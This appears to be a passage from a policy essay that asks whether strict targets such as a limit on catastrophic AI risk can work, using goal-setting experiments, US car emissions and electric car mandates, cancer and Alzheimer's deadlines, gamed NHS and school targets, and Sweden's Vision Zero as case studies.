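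Students were especially likely to make false claims when they had only just missed their goal. Schweitzer and colleagues had expected this because a small lie is easier to excuse and a near miss is more painful to admit. A developer that estimates its risk at 1.1% against a limit of 1% is in a similar position, and it has much more room to adjust its assumptions than a student has when counting words. A developer that is a million times over the limit has less to gain from a small adjustment, so independent checks matter most when a company is close to its target. They may also matter more over time, since Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* reports a later study that linked a run of high goals to exhaustion and unethical behaviour.

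Schweitzer and Ordóñez later criticized goal setting more broadly with two other researchers. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) compares goals to "prescription-strength medication" that managers hand out as if it were harmless. Its main example is the Ford Pinto, which Ford wanted to weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and be on sale for 1970. Managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had carried out, and the car's fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. Ordóñez and colleagues link 53 deaths to these fires.

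In another experiment, Barry Staw and Richard Boettger asked students to correct a paragraph for a college brochure that had grammatical mistakes and obvious mistakes in content. Students told to correct one kind of mistake were less likely to fix both kinds than students told to do their best. A safety target could similarly lead people to neglect dangers it leaves out, which was Karnofsky's worry about the attention Anthropic gave to protecting model weights.

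Locke and Latham replied the same year in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused their critics of relying on anecdotes and misrepresenting the research, and pointed out that they had written about the pitfalls of goal setting themselves. They were right about the anecdotes. The critics picked the Pinto because it ended badly, just as advocates of stretch goals pick cases that ended well, and neither kind of case shows how often goals do harm. The experiments on misreporting and narrow attention are better evidence. They support the limited conclusion that hard goals need honest measurement and someone to watch what the goals leave out, which Locke and Latham had little reason to reject.

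### From an hour's game to years of research

The main experiments on hard goals used goals that the researchers knew people could reach. About a tenth of pilot players had reached each of two goals, the nine words and the airline's stretch profit. Students in the phone company game heard that earlier players had found 21% difficult but attainable. These players did not know how to reach the goal, but the games' designers had decided in advance which strategies would work, so a route always existed. By contrast, no one knows whether a method for controlling superintelligent AI systems exists.

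The games also gave players the feedback that Locke and Latham consider essential. Players saw their company's profit or market share after every round and could drop a bad strategy within minutes. People trying to prevent a rare catastrophe might work for years without any comparable sign of whether they were making progress.

The difference in timescale could bias the results in either direction. The phone company game took about an hour and a half, and a student at a computer can't hire specialists, build new instruments or follow up an accidental discovery, as a research programme can over ten years. The experiments may therefore underestimate what can be achieved with a hard goal. But commitment to the airline's stretch goal fell noticeably within three runs of a game, and a ten-year programme also has to survive changes of leadership, budget cuts and competitors that go ahead without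 waiting.

*Goal setting in teams* observes that most of the evidence on learning goals comes from people working alone. A company's safety researchers compete with other departments for staff and computing power, and a better kind of goal may not help them if they lose that competition. Experiments inside real organisations could settle some of this, but Gary found that few organisations are willing to give similar departments different goals and then stick to them. Most evidence on long research programmes with hard goals therefore comes from history, where nobody can observe what the same programme would have achieved without the goal.

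## Laws and research programmes that demanded a technology nobody had

At the end of 1970, the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars by the middle of the decade. No company could yet build such a car. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) uses the term "technology forcing" for a regulator mandating a standard that existing technology cannot meet. The law is probably the closest historical parallel to a strict limit on AI risk, because Congress fixed the result first and left companies to find the means.

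### The 90% cut in car emissions

Earlier federal law had tied emission limits to what was already feasible, and progress was slow. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) quotes a cabinet secretary's 1967 complaint that the state of the art "tended to meander along" until some regulation gave it a pull. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls.

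From the 1975 model year, the new limits allowed a car to emit at most 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. From 1976, they also allowed at most 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Carmakers could use any technology, but each car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. The National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) confirms that in 1970 it was unclear how anyone would meet the limits. Ford told Congress that its technology "would not permit us to continue to produce cars after January 1, 1975", according to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*.

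Engineers did have a promising idea, the catalytic converter. This is a canister in the exhaust pipe, coated inside with metals such as platinum that make pollutants react to form less harmful gases. A 1979 study for the U.S. Department of Transportation traces the type that most cars later used to research by carmakers and chemical firms in the 1950s. But the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst, and nobody had shown that a converter could last 50,000 miles. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, found that the device would survive on unleaded petrol. Carmakers could not make that fuel generally available on their own, but the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to do so by July 1974.

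### The dispute over one more year

Congress had allowed companies to ask the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year, a provision one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The EPA could agree only if the delay was essential to the public interest or public health, the company had tried in good faith to comply, and it had shown that the technology was not available. A study by the National Academy of Sciences also had to give no reason to think the technology was available.

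Volvo applied in March 1972, and four American manufacturers soon followed. The EPA collected results from 500 test cars. Only one met the limits, and none had run the full 50,000 miles. William Ruckelshaus, who led the agency, still refused the suspension, relying on a prediction:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For Ford's hydrocarbons the EPA calculated a factor of 0.80, which implied that the exhaust would get cleaner as the car aged. The Academy used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams at 4,000 miles would pass at 0.24 grams using the EPA's factor but fail at 0.75 grams using the Academy's. General Motors (GM) had done little testing of the best kind of catalyst, so the EPA took the emissions of GM cars without converters and calculated how much a converter tested by other companies, mainly Ford, would reduce them.

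In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the agency. The law required companies to prove that the technology was unavailable, but the judges held that they had done so with the failed tests, and that the EPA then had to show that its prediction was reliable. The judges also reasoned that a needless delay would do little harm, because 1974 models already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars, while mistakenly refusing a delay could stop production in an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs.

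The judges were sure that the government would never shut the industry down. They expected that if any of the three big carmakers missed the limits, officials would relax them to whatever the slowest company could manage. Ford, which seemed to be ahead of GM, would then have paid for equipment that made its cars more expensive and less pleasant to drive. Companies that expect a target to be relaxed may therefore do better by falling behind.

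Ruckelshaus granted the extra year on 11 April, in the EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), but set interim limits of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide, with stricter ones for California. The interim limits still required cuts of about 63% and 56% from 1970 levels, compared with 90% under the final limits. Time reported that GM's chairman was "dismayed" by the interim limits.

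### When carmakers met the limits

Most new American cars in the 1975 model year had a two-way catalytic converter, which burns off hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but doesn't reduce nitrogen oxides. Congress and the EPA then postponed the final limits several more times, partly because of the energy crisis and a fear that converters gave off sulphuric acid. Congress reached a final settlement in 1977, and Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) give its dates in *Innovation and Technology Policy*.

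| Pollutant | Limit in grams per mile | Original model year | Year the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1981, relaxed to 1.0 |

The relaxed limit for nitrogen oxides meant a cut of about 75%. Nitrogen oxides were the hardest pollutant to control because they have to lose oxygen, while hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide have to gain it. A three-way converter does both, but only if the engine gets almost exactly the right mixture of air and fuel, which requires an oxygen sensor and electronic controls. Volvo was already selling cars with this system in California in the 1977 model year, and the U.S. Department of Transportation study judged that it could meet the original 1976 standards. Congress therefore gave up the stricter limit just as a way to meet it appeared, although fitting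 the system to every large American car was a bigger task. In 1990 Congress ordered a further 60% cut in nitrogen oxides starting in 1994, which brought the limit to the original 0.4 grams 18 years late.

Carmakers missed every original deadline, but within about a decade they had invented or perfected the technology they needed to meet the standards. The law failed as a way to get clean air by 1975, but it did get companies to build something they had said they could not build.

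### Why the emissions law did better than the airbag rule

In 1970 federal regulators tried the same strategy on the same companies. The Transportation Department's safety agency ordered carmakers to install devices that would protect people automatically in a crash, which in practice meant airbags. The rule was to apply to front seats from July 1973 and to all seats a year later. GM had airbags in some cars by 1973, but regulators kept postponing and rewriting the rule, and airbags did not become compulsory in the front of every new car until the 1998 model year.

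Gerard and Lave attribute the difference mainly to how the two agencies carried out their rules. The safety agency could postpone its own deadline, so carmakers had good reason to lobby and sue it. The EPA needed an act of Congress for any delay beyond the short suspension, which made its deadline more credible. Companies still differed in how credible they found it. Hudson's *Regulator credibility* quotes a passage contrasting GM and Ford, which invested heavily in pollution controls, with Chrysler, which may have held back because it doubted the law would be enforced.

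Lee and colleagues object that this explanation treats the technology as a "black-box". Gerard and Lave assume that carmakers had suitable devices in time in both cases, but a first working system is a poor guide to how hard it is for carmakers and their suppliers to perfect one. Two cases cannot settle the matter, because both the devices and the agencies differed. However, earlier work by Lee and colleagues, which used patents to measure invention, found that the emissions law drove innovation in emission control.

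The suspension provision helped spread information about pollution controls, an effect Congress may not have intended. The settlement of the 1969 lawsuit barred carmakers from sharing research on these controls, and Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the "information vacuum" that followed. To win a suspension, companies had to show the EPA their test results at public hearings, where regulators, suppliers and rival carmakers could see how far the technology had come.

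### California's electric car quota

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) ordered the largest carmakers to sell some cars with no exhaust emissions. Collantes's *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate* gives the quotas as 2% of new cars from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003, with a review every two years. GM had displayed an electric prototype in January 1990, which encouraged regulators to think the goal was realistic.

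Although a prototype existed, batteries were still heavy and expensive, gave cars a short range, and improved more slowly than CARB had expected. In 1996 CARB suspended the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10% quota for 2003. According to CARB's *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*, binding agreements with seven manufacturers would replace the first quota, and buyers would decide how many electric cars companies sold. California had about 1,200 registered electric cars at the time.

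The 2003 quota did not last either. CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) records that in 2001 the board reduced it from 10% of the large makers' sales, which would have been about 100,000 vehicles, to between 4,450 and 15,450. Carmakers then won a court order that blocked the rule, and CARB rewrote it again in 2003. GM ended its electric car programme after leasing about 1,100 cars, most of which it destroyed.

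In *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, a review of research for policymakers, Hart (2018) calls the quota a good example of overreach. Companies look for something better only if they expect compliance to be expensive and see a promising way to bring the cost down. Hart says carmakers saw no such way and spent a decade on lobbying and lawsuits instead of new vehicles.

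That judgement looks harsher now than it did in 2018. CARB never repealed the mandate entirely, and a later version let companies that sold more electric cars than required sell credits to those that sold fewer. Tesla earned about $68 million from these credits in the first quarter of 2013, when it reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million. The Daily Bruin (2025) reports that zero-emission vehicles, including plug-in hybrids, made up 29.1% of new car purchases in California in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers were rushing to claim a federal tax credit before it expired. The batteries that made this possible came largely from the electronics industry, so the mandate probably did more to create a market than to produce the central invention.

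The next target was to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. California needs federal permission, called a waiver, to set its own standards, and on 12 June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution of Congress revoking the waiver. California and ten other states sued the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attempts To Catch a "Waive"* (2025), and the case was still in the district court that December. Congress and the president had overruled California seven years after Hart listed it as a place where companies would innovate because they had little hope of getting a higher authority to overrule the regulator.

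### Ending death from cancer by 2015

In early 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the US National Cancer Institute, set a goal of eliminating suffering and death due to cancer by 2015. The disease was killing more than 500,000 Americans a year. He hoped that doctors would prevent some cancers, catch others early and keep the rest under control, but he did not promise to eliminate cancer itself.

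The goal came before the plan. Oncology News International's *NCI Outlines Strategies to End Ca Death by 2015* reports that von Eschenbach challenged his staff to find strategies for reaching it, and that the institute published them in 2006. He based his confidence on the speed of recent discoveries, and Goldberg's *Alliteration And Prayer Were His Tools For Making Progress Possible For People* describes speeches about an "exponential" rate of progress that would make the goal attainable. When advisers questioned him in June 2003, he denied that the expectation was unrealistic, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003).

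He also used the goal to ask for money. That October he signed a budget request that ended its appeal to Congress with "We will not fail!" (von Eschenbach, 2003). In 2005 a senator asked what it would take to meet the goal five years sooner. But the institute's budget grew more slowly than inflation, from about $4.6 billion in 2003 to about $4.95 billion in 2015.

Von Eschenbach left to run the Food and Drug Administration in 2006. In March that year he wrote of the "bold goal" that "we are defined not by goals, but by accomplishments", and his successors did not pursue the deadline. Cancer killed about 557,000 Americans in 2003 and about 596,000 in 2015. Deaths rose as the population grew and aged, but the age-adjusted death rate fell by about 17%. That decline saved many lives, but it had begun in the early 1990s, so there is little reason to credit the goal.

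### Treating Alzheimer's disease by 2025

In May 2012, the US government published a plan for Alzheimer's disease whose first goal was to prevent and effectively treat the disease by 2025. At the time, existing drugs only eased some symptoms for a while. The Associated Press reported in *US wants effective Alzheimer's treatment by 2025* (2012) that a draft of the plan set the date without explaining how to pay for the research.

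*National Alzheimer's Project*, a 2026 review by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, reports that federal research funding for Alzheimer's and related dementias rose almost ninefold, from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024. The deadline probably helped, because a 2014 law required the National Institutes of Health to tell Congress each year what it would need to reach the 2025 goal. But the National Cancer Institute had long sent Congress a similar request, and its deadline brought no comparable increase. Alzheimer's research started from a much smaller budget and had an effective lobby, so the deadline alone cannot explain the difference.

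Regulators have since approved two drugs that slow the early stages of the disease. In the main trial of one of them, lecanemab, patients declined 27% less over 18 months than patients on a placebo, but many doctors doubt families would notice the difference. Doctors can also now detect signs of the disease with a blood test, where they once needed a brain scan or spinal fluid. Companies developed both drugs from a theory much older than the plan, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from the extra public money.

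The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) admitted that the country had missed the goal. HHS's *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) says that the disease is "not yet entirely preventable or treatable", which understates the problem, because nobody can stop the disease. Officials also cannot say how close they came. GAO found that the project had no near-term goals with a measure, a target and a date. HHS had published targets and dates for some activities but stopped in 2020, partly because compiling them was onerous.

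A new plan with revised goals for the next decade is due in late 2026. The NAPA Advisory Council's *2026 NAPA Recommendations* (2026), a draft from the plan's official advisers, promises that the goals of accurate diagnosis, prevention and treatment "will be met" in five years if the government invests well. The department had dismissed 11 of the council's 12 outside members in August 2025, so most of the people making this promise had no part in the earlier one.

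### What an AI risk target would have in common with these cases

The four goals differ in whether anyone could measure the result, whether there was a plausible way to achieve it, what happened to those who failed, how the deadline could be changed, and whether competitors faced the same rule.

| Goal | Measurable result | Route at the start | Penalty | Extensions | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
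| Car emissions, 1970 | Grams per mile | Converters that did not yet last | No sale of cars that failed | One year, on four conditions | All passenger cars sold in the US |
| Electric cars, 1990 | Share of sales | Prototypes with poor batteries | Fines | Reviews every two years, with no limit on changes | Large makers in one state |
| Cancer, 2003 | Deaths, but not suffering | Earlier detection and new drugs, far from sufficient | None | None | Not relevant |
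| Alzheimer's, 2012 | "Effectively treat" left undefined | Theories but no drug that slowed the disease | None | None | Not relevant |

An AI target's greatest weakness would be the difficulty of measuring compliance. The EPA could run a car on rollers and measure its emissions in grams per mile, and even then it argued with the Academy about how the same car would perform after 50,000 miles. There is no comparable test for whether a limit on the yearly probability of extinction has been met. The emissions law would be a much better model for a narrower requirement, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks in a regulator's tests.

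The likely route also depends on the danger. Safeguards against misuse resemble the catalytic converter in 1970, since developers have working versions that fail too often. Controlling a system more capable than its makers is closer to the problem of Alzheimer's disease in 2012, when researchers had competing theories. Governments can improve the odds in either case. The EPA required unleaded petrol and helped pay for three pilot plants to test devices that remove sulphur from power station smoke. Hart reports that these devices proved inexpensive, although the industry had predicted bankruptcies.

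Russell's limit carries a severe penalty, because a developer that missed it could not release its system. But a government might not enforce the limit against every leading developer at once. The judges in 1973 thought such enforcement unthinkable for carmakers, and AI companies could hope that if they all failed together, the government would relax the limit. Interim limits partly solved this problem for cars. A government could likewise require a reduction in risk that it believed achievable now, and keep the final limit for later.

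An extension is far more dangerous for AI than it was for cars. The court favoured delay because one more year of slightly dirtier cars would do modest harm, while mistakenly refusing an extension could wreck an industry. If the danger is extinction, mistakenly granting one could be by far the worse error, and the same reasoning would favour refusal. A law could still copy the hearings by giving a developer more time for research, but not permission to release, if the developer shows regulators and rivals what it has tried.

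Equal treatment is the hardest feature to reproduce across borders. A Japanese company had to meet American emissions limits to sell cars in the United States, and the cars it sold at home did not pollute American cities. An AI system built abroad could harm Americans even if nobody in the United States could buy it. A national limit would keep domestic competitors from undercutting each other, but covering all the danger would take an international agreement.

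### Whether only the successes are remembered

People who argue for technology forcing nearly always cite the catalytic converter, usually alongside the replacement of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The airbag rule, from the same year as the 1970 emissions law, gets much less attention. Even the emissions law once looked like a failure. Resources for the Future's *Clean Air Amendments of 1977*, written after Congress had revised the law, describes unmet standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement hampered by lawsuits. Cities also remained more polluted than the 1970 act allowed. People who call the law a success today are thinking of the catalytic converter and seldom mention the deadlines the law set.

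People also remember famous failures, such as the cancer deadline, so the record is not biased entirely towards successes. The goals most likely to be forgotten are those that were announced, never funded and quietly dropped, since nobody had much reason to write their history. To estimate how often goals that demand a new technology succeed, researchers would have to track every one that governments adopted in some period, including the obscure ones. Hart's review instead identifies twelve conditions that make innovation more likely, including credible enforcement and spare resources, and warns that no combination of them guarantees it.

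Whether a target seems to have succeeded also depends on when it is judged. In 2003 California had missed its 10% quota by a huge margin, but two decades later electric cars' share of sales was well above 10%. A pollution target met 20 years late still does most of its good, because each cleaner car helps from the day it replaces a dirty one. Meeting a limit on catastrophic AI risk late is less useful if developers may release systems that exceed it in the meantime.

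## Public-service targets that were gamed, missed or repealed

The EPA could test a carmaker's vehicles itself, but hospitals and schools usually supply the figures governments use to judge them. If their staff face punishment for missing a target and don't know how to meet it, changing the figures may be easier than improving the service. Politicians who expect to miss their own targets can also change the law.

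### Waiting times in England

In 2001 the British government began publishing a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each hospital and ambulance service in the English National Health Service (NHS). The ratings drew on about 50 measures, but a few key targets, mainly for waiting times, counted most. Managers whose organisations did badly risked losing their jobs. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet industrial planning.

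Reported waiting times fell quickly:

- In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did.
- Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some still managed only 40%. The target began to count towards their stars in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70%.
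- By March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. The share of waiting patients who had was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services but did not shame or punish managers in this way, and their reported waits did not generally improve. The comparison is good evidence that the sanctions made a difference. The ambulance figures also support this conclusion, since the target had existed for years before it had much effect.

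Some of the recorded improvement was not real. Inspectors found signs that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Normally, the number of calls tails off gradually as response times get longer. These services had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded slightly slower responses as on time. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

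Hospitals also gamed targets for emergency departments. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed those ambulances in reaching other people. Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

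The worst case was at an eye clinic, where the hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

### What a target system takes for granted

Bevan and Hood argue that governing by targets depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole. They borrow a distinction between indicators that work like dials, which give a reading people can act on, and tin openers, which only show that something needs investigating. A waiting time is close to a dial, but a hospital's death rate is a tin opener, because a hospital that treats sicker patients will have more deaths however good its doctors are. The star ratings largely left out the quality of treatment, and a separate study found no relationship between a hospital's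 stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

The other assumption is that people will not game the measure much. Some managers are honest even when it hurts them. In 2000 a London hospital twice reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and suspended the operations before the government acted. But fewer managers will stay honest if they lose their jobs for admitting they missed a target and get three stars for falsely claiming they met it. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target.

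A minister who hears that a hospital has met its target cannot tell whether the hospital improved, improved at the expense of something nobody measured, met the letter of the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or invented the figures. Patient surveys help a little. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77% of the patients surveyed said they had, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but their answers suggest that the service had improved and was still well short of the official figure.

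Bevan and Hood would keep targets but make them harder to game. Auditors would check the data regularly, which nobody was doing, and inspectors would visit at random. Managers would know the general standard in advance, but not exactly what officials would measure or when. An AI regulator could similarly keep its test questions secret and choose unpredictably which models to retest.

Sanctions helped shorten waiting times partly because hospitals had some idea how to do so, for instance by hiring staff or running extra clinics. The sanctions became much less effective when demand outgrew capacity. The last star ratings appeared in July 2005 (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). The four-hour target remained, but in 2010 the government lowered it from 98% of patients to 95%. English hospitals last met the lower figure in July 2015, and ministers have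 since set interim goals as low as 76%.

### Every American pupil proficient by 2014

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required every pupil in American public schools to be "proficient" in reading and mathematics by the 2013–14 school year. No large school system had ever reached that target. Education Week's overview of the law, *No Child Left Behind*, explains that states had to test pupils in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school. They also had to publish separate results for groups such as poor children, racial minorities, pupils still learning English and pupils in special education, so a school could no longer hide one group's failure behind a good average.

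Congress let each state decide what "proficient" meant, so a state could get closer to 100% by making its tests easier. Federal researchers found that 15 states lowered at least one of their standards between 2005 and 2007. States could also leave most of the required improvement until the final years. California required 24.4% of primary school pupils to be proficient in English in 2007 and planned to raise the figure by nearly 11 percentage points every year until it reached 100% in 2014.

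According to the Oklahoma Policy Institute's *No Child Left Behind (NCLB)*, schools that missed these targets for two years or more faced increasingly serious sanctions, which began with letting pupils transfer elsewhere and could end with replacing the school's staff. By 2011 nearly half of American public schools were missing their yearly goals. With so many schools failing, a failing grade did little to identify those that most needed help, and the sanctions could not show schools how to bring every child up to the required standard.

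Congress could not agree on a new law to replace the No Child Left Behind Act, so the Obama administration offered states waivers from it. Ballotpedia's *No Child Left Behind Act* dates the first ten waivers to 9 February 2012, and 42 states had received one by the start of 2014. Under a waiver, a state could move the deadline for 100% proficiency to 2020 or aim to halve, within six years, the share of pupils who were not proficient, according to *Every Student Succeeds Act* (2016), a comparison of the old and new rules.

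*States Punch Reset Button With NCLB Waivers* (McNeil, 2012) found that most states with waivers adopted different goals for different groups of pupils. Suppose 40% of poor pupils and 80% of other pupils were proficient. Halving each group's shortfall from 100% would mean reaching 70% for poor pupils and 90% for the others. Schools would face the demanding task of raising poor pupils' proficiency rate three times as much, but the state would officially accept that 30% of poor pupils would fall short. The pupils the law had promised to stop leaving behind therefore bore most of the risk when states dropped the goal of full proficiency.

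The waivers didn't solve the underlying problems. Kurtz (2014) reports in *NCLB Policies Live On Despite Waivers* that many states still identified weak schools mainly from a single year's test scores. In *Sheen Fades as NCLB Waivers Near Three-Year Mark*, Klein (2014) describes backtracking by federal officials and a confusing variety of state systems. No state had reached 100% proficiency by the deadline.

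In December 2015 Congress replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which lets states set their own long-term goals but still requires them to test pupils and publish results for each group. On the national reading test in 2024, a third of eighth-graders scored below the basic level, the largest share on record. The pandemic explains some of that, but the weakest pupils' scores had begun to fall several years earlier, while the waivers from the federal goal were in force. Nobody can show how much losing that goal contributed.

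The economists Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob found that the law raised younger pupils' mathematics scores but not their reading scores. The Hechinger Report credits the law with starting a conversation about what all pupils should be able to do, but calls the gains small for one whose designers had "aimed for the moon".

### Britain's child poverty targets

The United Kingdom's Child Poverty Act made ending child poverty by 2020 a legal goal (Scottish Government, *Child Poverty Act 2010*, 2026). Parliament passed it in 2010 with all-party support, shortly before Labour lost power. Ministers had a legal duty to meet four targets, the best known of which was that fewer than 10% of children should live in households with less than 60% of the median income. The others covered families that could not afford basic goods, had incomes below a fixed line, or stayed poor for years.

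Unlike American schools, the government knew it could meet its targets by giving poor families more money, but it was unwilling to pay for this during years of spending cuts. Tracey, a Conservative member of Parliament, later defended the repeal by arguing that income targets had led Labour to keep spending more on payments to families without tackling the causes of poverty.

As the deadline approached, critics objected to the measure. The Centre for Social Justice's *Child Poverty 2020* discusses what would happen if the government missed the targets and urges the next government to reform the act. The think tank wanted a measure that included family breakdown, educational failure, addiction and debt. Its founder, Iain Duncan Smith, was by then the minister responsible for the targets. In July 2015 he announced that the government would replace them with a duty to report on how many children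 lived in workless households and how well children did at school, according to Nursery World's *Government scraps Child Poverty Act* (2015).

The relative-income measure could mislead, as its critics said. In 2010–11 the number of children below the line fell by 300,000, largely because the median income fell and lowered the line. But the act already addressed this with a fixed income line and a measure of what families could afford. The new measures had a bigger flaw, because most poor children had a parent in work and could stay poor even if worklessness fell to zero. The government also set no target for either new measure.

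Ministers had to meet the child poverty targets in the 2020–21 financial year, but Parliament repealed them in the *Welfare Reform and Work Act 2016*, about five years before that year ended. No minister was held accountable for missing the targets, because they no longer existed by 2020. The same law froze most working-age benefits and stopped extra support for a third or later child born after April 2017, so poor families, especially large ones, lost income as well as the legal commitment to protect it. Lister, a Labour peer, says the government also absorbed its child poverty unit into the work and pensions department.

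The government still publishes the income figures, as *Official UK & EU measures* notes, so anyone can see how far the country fell short. A fact check in the Jersey Evening Post puts relative child poverty at 3.2 million children, or 22%, in 2022–23, more than twice the old limit. A Labour government published a new strategy in December 2025 but did not restore the legal targets, though Scotland had set similar ones for 2030 in a 2017 law. Scotland has already missed its interim limit of 18%, with 22% of children in relative poverty in 2023–24.

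### Zero road deaths in Sweden

In the mid-1990s, Sweden's transport minister asked the national road administration how many traffic deaths it should aim for in the long term. Claes Tingvall, the administration's new director of traffic safety, answered "Zero!" Parliament adopted the idea in 1997 as Vision Zero, without a deadline. Nobody knew how to eliminate road deaths, and few expected it to happen soon.

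Sweden already used ordinary numerical targets for road deaths. Road Traffic Technology reports that the country had aimed to reduce deaths to 600 a year by 2000, achieved this by 1994, and then lowered the target to 400. It missed the new target, with 591 deaths in 2000. In 1998, Parliament had set another interim target of no more than 270 deaths in 2007, half the number in 1996. Sweden missed that too, with about 460 deaths a year between 2005 and 2007.

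The Swedish Road Administration's *Management by objectives for road safety work* (2008) explains why Sweden missed its road safety target. Sweden had introduced too few effective measures. Officials had set the target without consulting the organisations that would have to act on it, and it gave them little guidance on what to do. Nobody had paid enough attention to the yearly results until it was too late.

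For the next target, officials started with the measures. They identified 13 conditions that affect safety and set levels for most of them. By 2020, for example, 99% of people in cars should wear seat belts, and 80% of traffic on state roads should keep to the speed limit. Three-quarters of traffic on roads with limits above 80 kilometres an hour should travel on roads that separate oncoming vehicles. The International Transport Forum sets out how they turned these changes into a number of deaths. They multiplied an initial estimate of 424 lives saved by 0.6, presumably because different measures would save some of the same people:

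424 × 0.6 ≈ 254

460 − 254 = 206

The recommended limit was 220, which left a small margin, and Parliament adopted it in 2009. Each year, analysts compared the results with the plan, and the police, local authorities, carmakers and others met to discuss them.

Sweden met the target, with 204 deaths in 2020. The pandemic had reduced traffic, but deaths had already fallen to just above the limit of 220 in 2019. However, official figures from 2010 onward excluded suicides, which the starting figure of 460 had included. *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025), a summary from the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket), counts 21 suicides in 2024 and calls that lower than usual. If 2020 was a typical year, including suicides would have put the total slightly above 220. This makes the success less clear-cut, but a drop from 460 to around 230 would still be impressive.

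Progress has since stalled. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025*, the official statistics, records 203 road deaths in 2025, almost the same number as five years earlier. Meeting the 2030 target of at most 133 would require deaths to fall by about 8% a year.

### What the goal of zero added

The interim targets set how much to improve and by when, while the goal of zero changed what people counted as a solution. *Mission-oriented innovation policy*, by Craens, Frenken and Meelen, draws on interviews with 14 people, most of them closely involved in the policy. It concludes that the policy led officials to start from what they should do, whereas earlier policy had started from what they could do. Officials also became more interested in preventing deaths than in preventing accidents. They replaced ordinary junctions with roundabouts, where there can be more collisions but fewer people die because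 cars go slowly.

Vision Zero also made the people who design roads and vehicles responsible for the consequences of drivers' mistakes. If drivers sometimes drift into oncoming traffic, engineers should make sure nobody dies as a result. Sweden put wire barriers down the middle of many three-lane roads, which alternate between two lanes in one direction and two in the other. These barriers reduced deaths by up to 80% and cost less than building a four-lane road. Sweden opened the first such road in 1998, only a year after the vote, so engineers must already have had the idea. Vision Zero seems to have done more to get existing ideas widely used than to produce new ones.

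Zero was also easier to defend in public than any other number. A politician who proposed 50 deaths a year would have to explain why those 50 were acceptable. Because zero had no deadline, missing the 2007 target did not discredit it, and officials still had a reason to set another target. The British government had no such goal left once it repealed the targets for 2020. But Sweden had already tightened its road targets before Vision Zero existed, so political habit may partly explain why it kept setting new ones.

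Critics called Sweden's goal of eliminating road deaths and serious injuries irrational because nobody could reach it. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007), in *Vision Zero*, reply that people need only be able to get closer to a goal, as political movements have long done with freedom and justice. People in Sweden kept working on road safety after the country missed a target, which supports both this reply and Edvardsson Björnberg's defence of utopian goals.

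Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, raised a more serious objection in 1999. He argued that preventing the last few road deaths could be so expensive that the same money would save more lives elsewhere. His prediction of extra deaths depends on an uncertain link between a country's income and its death rate, but the basic point about priorities is sound. A target of zero gives a government a direction without establishing how much it should spend. Elvik did not oppose ambitious targets, and in an earlier study he had found that Norwegian counties with highly ambitious numerical targets reduced their accident rates most, although those counties may also have cared more about safety to begin with.

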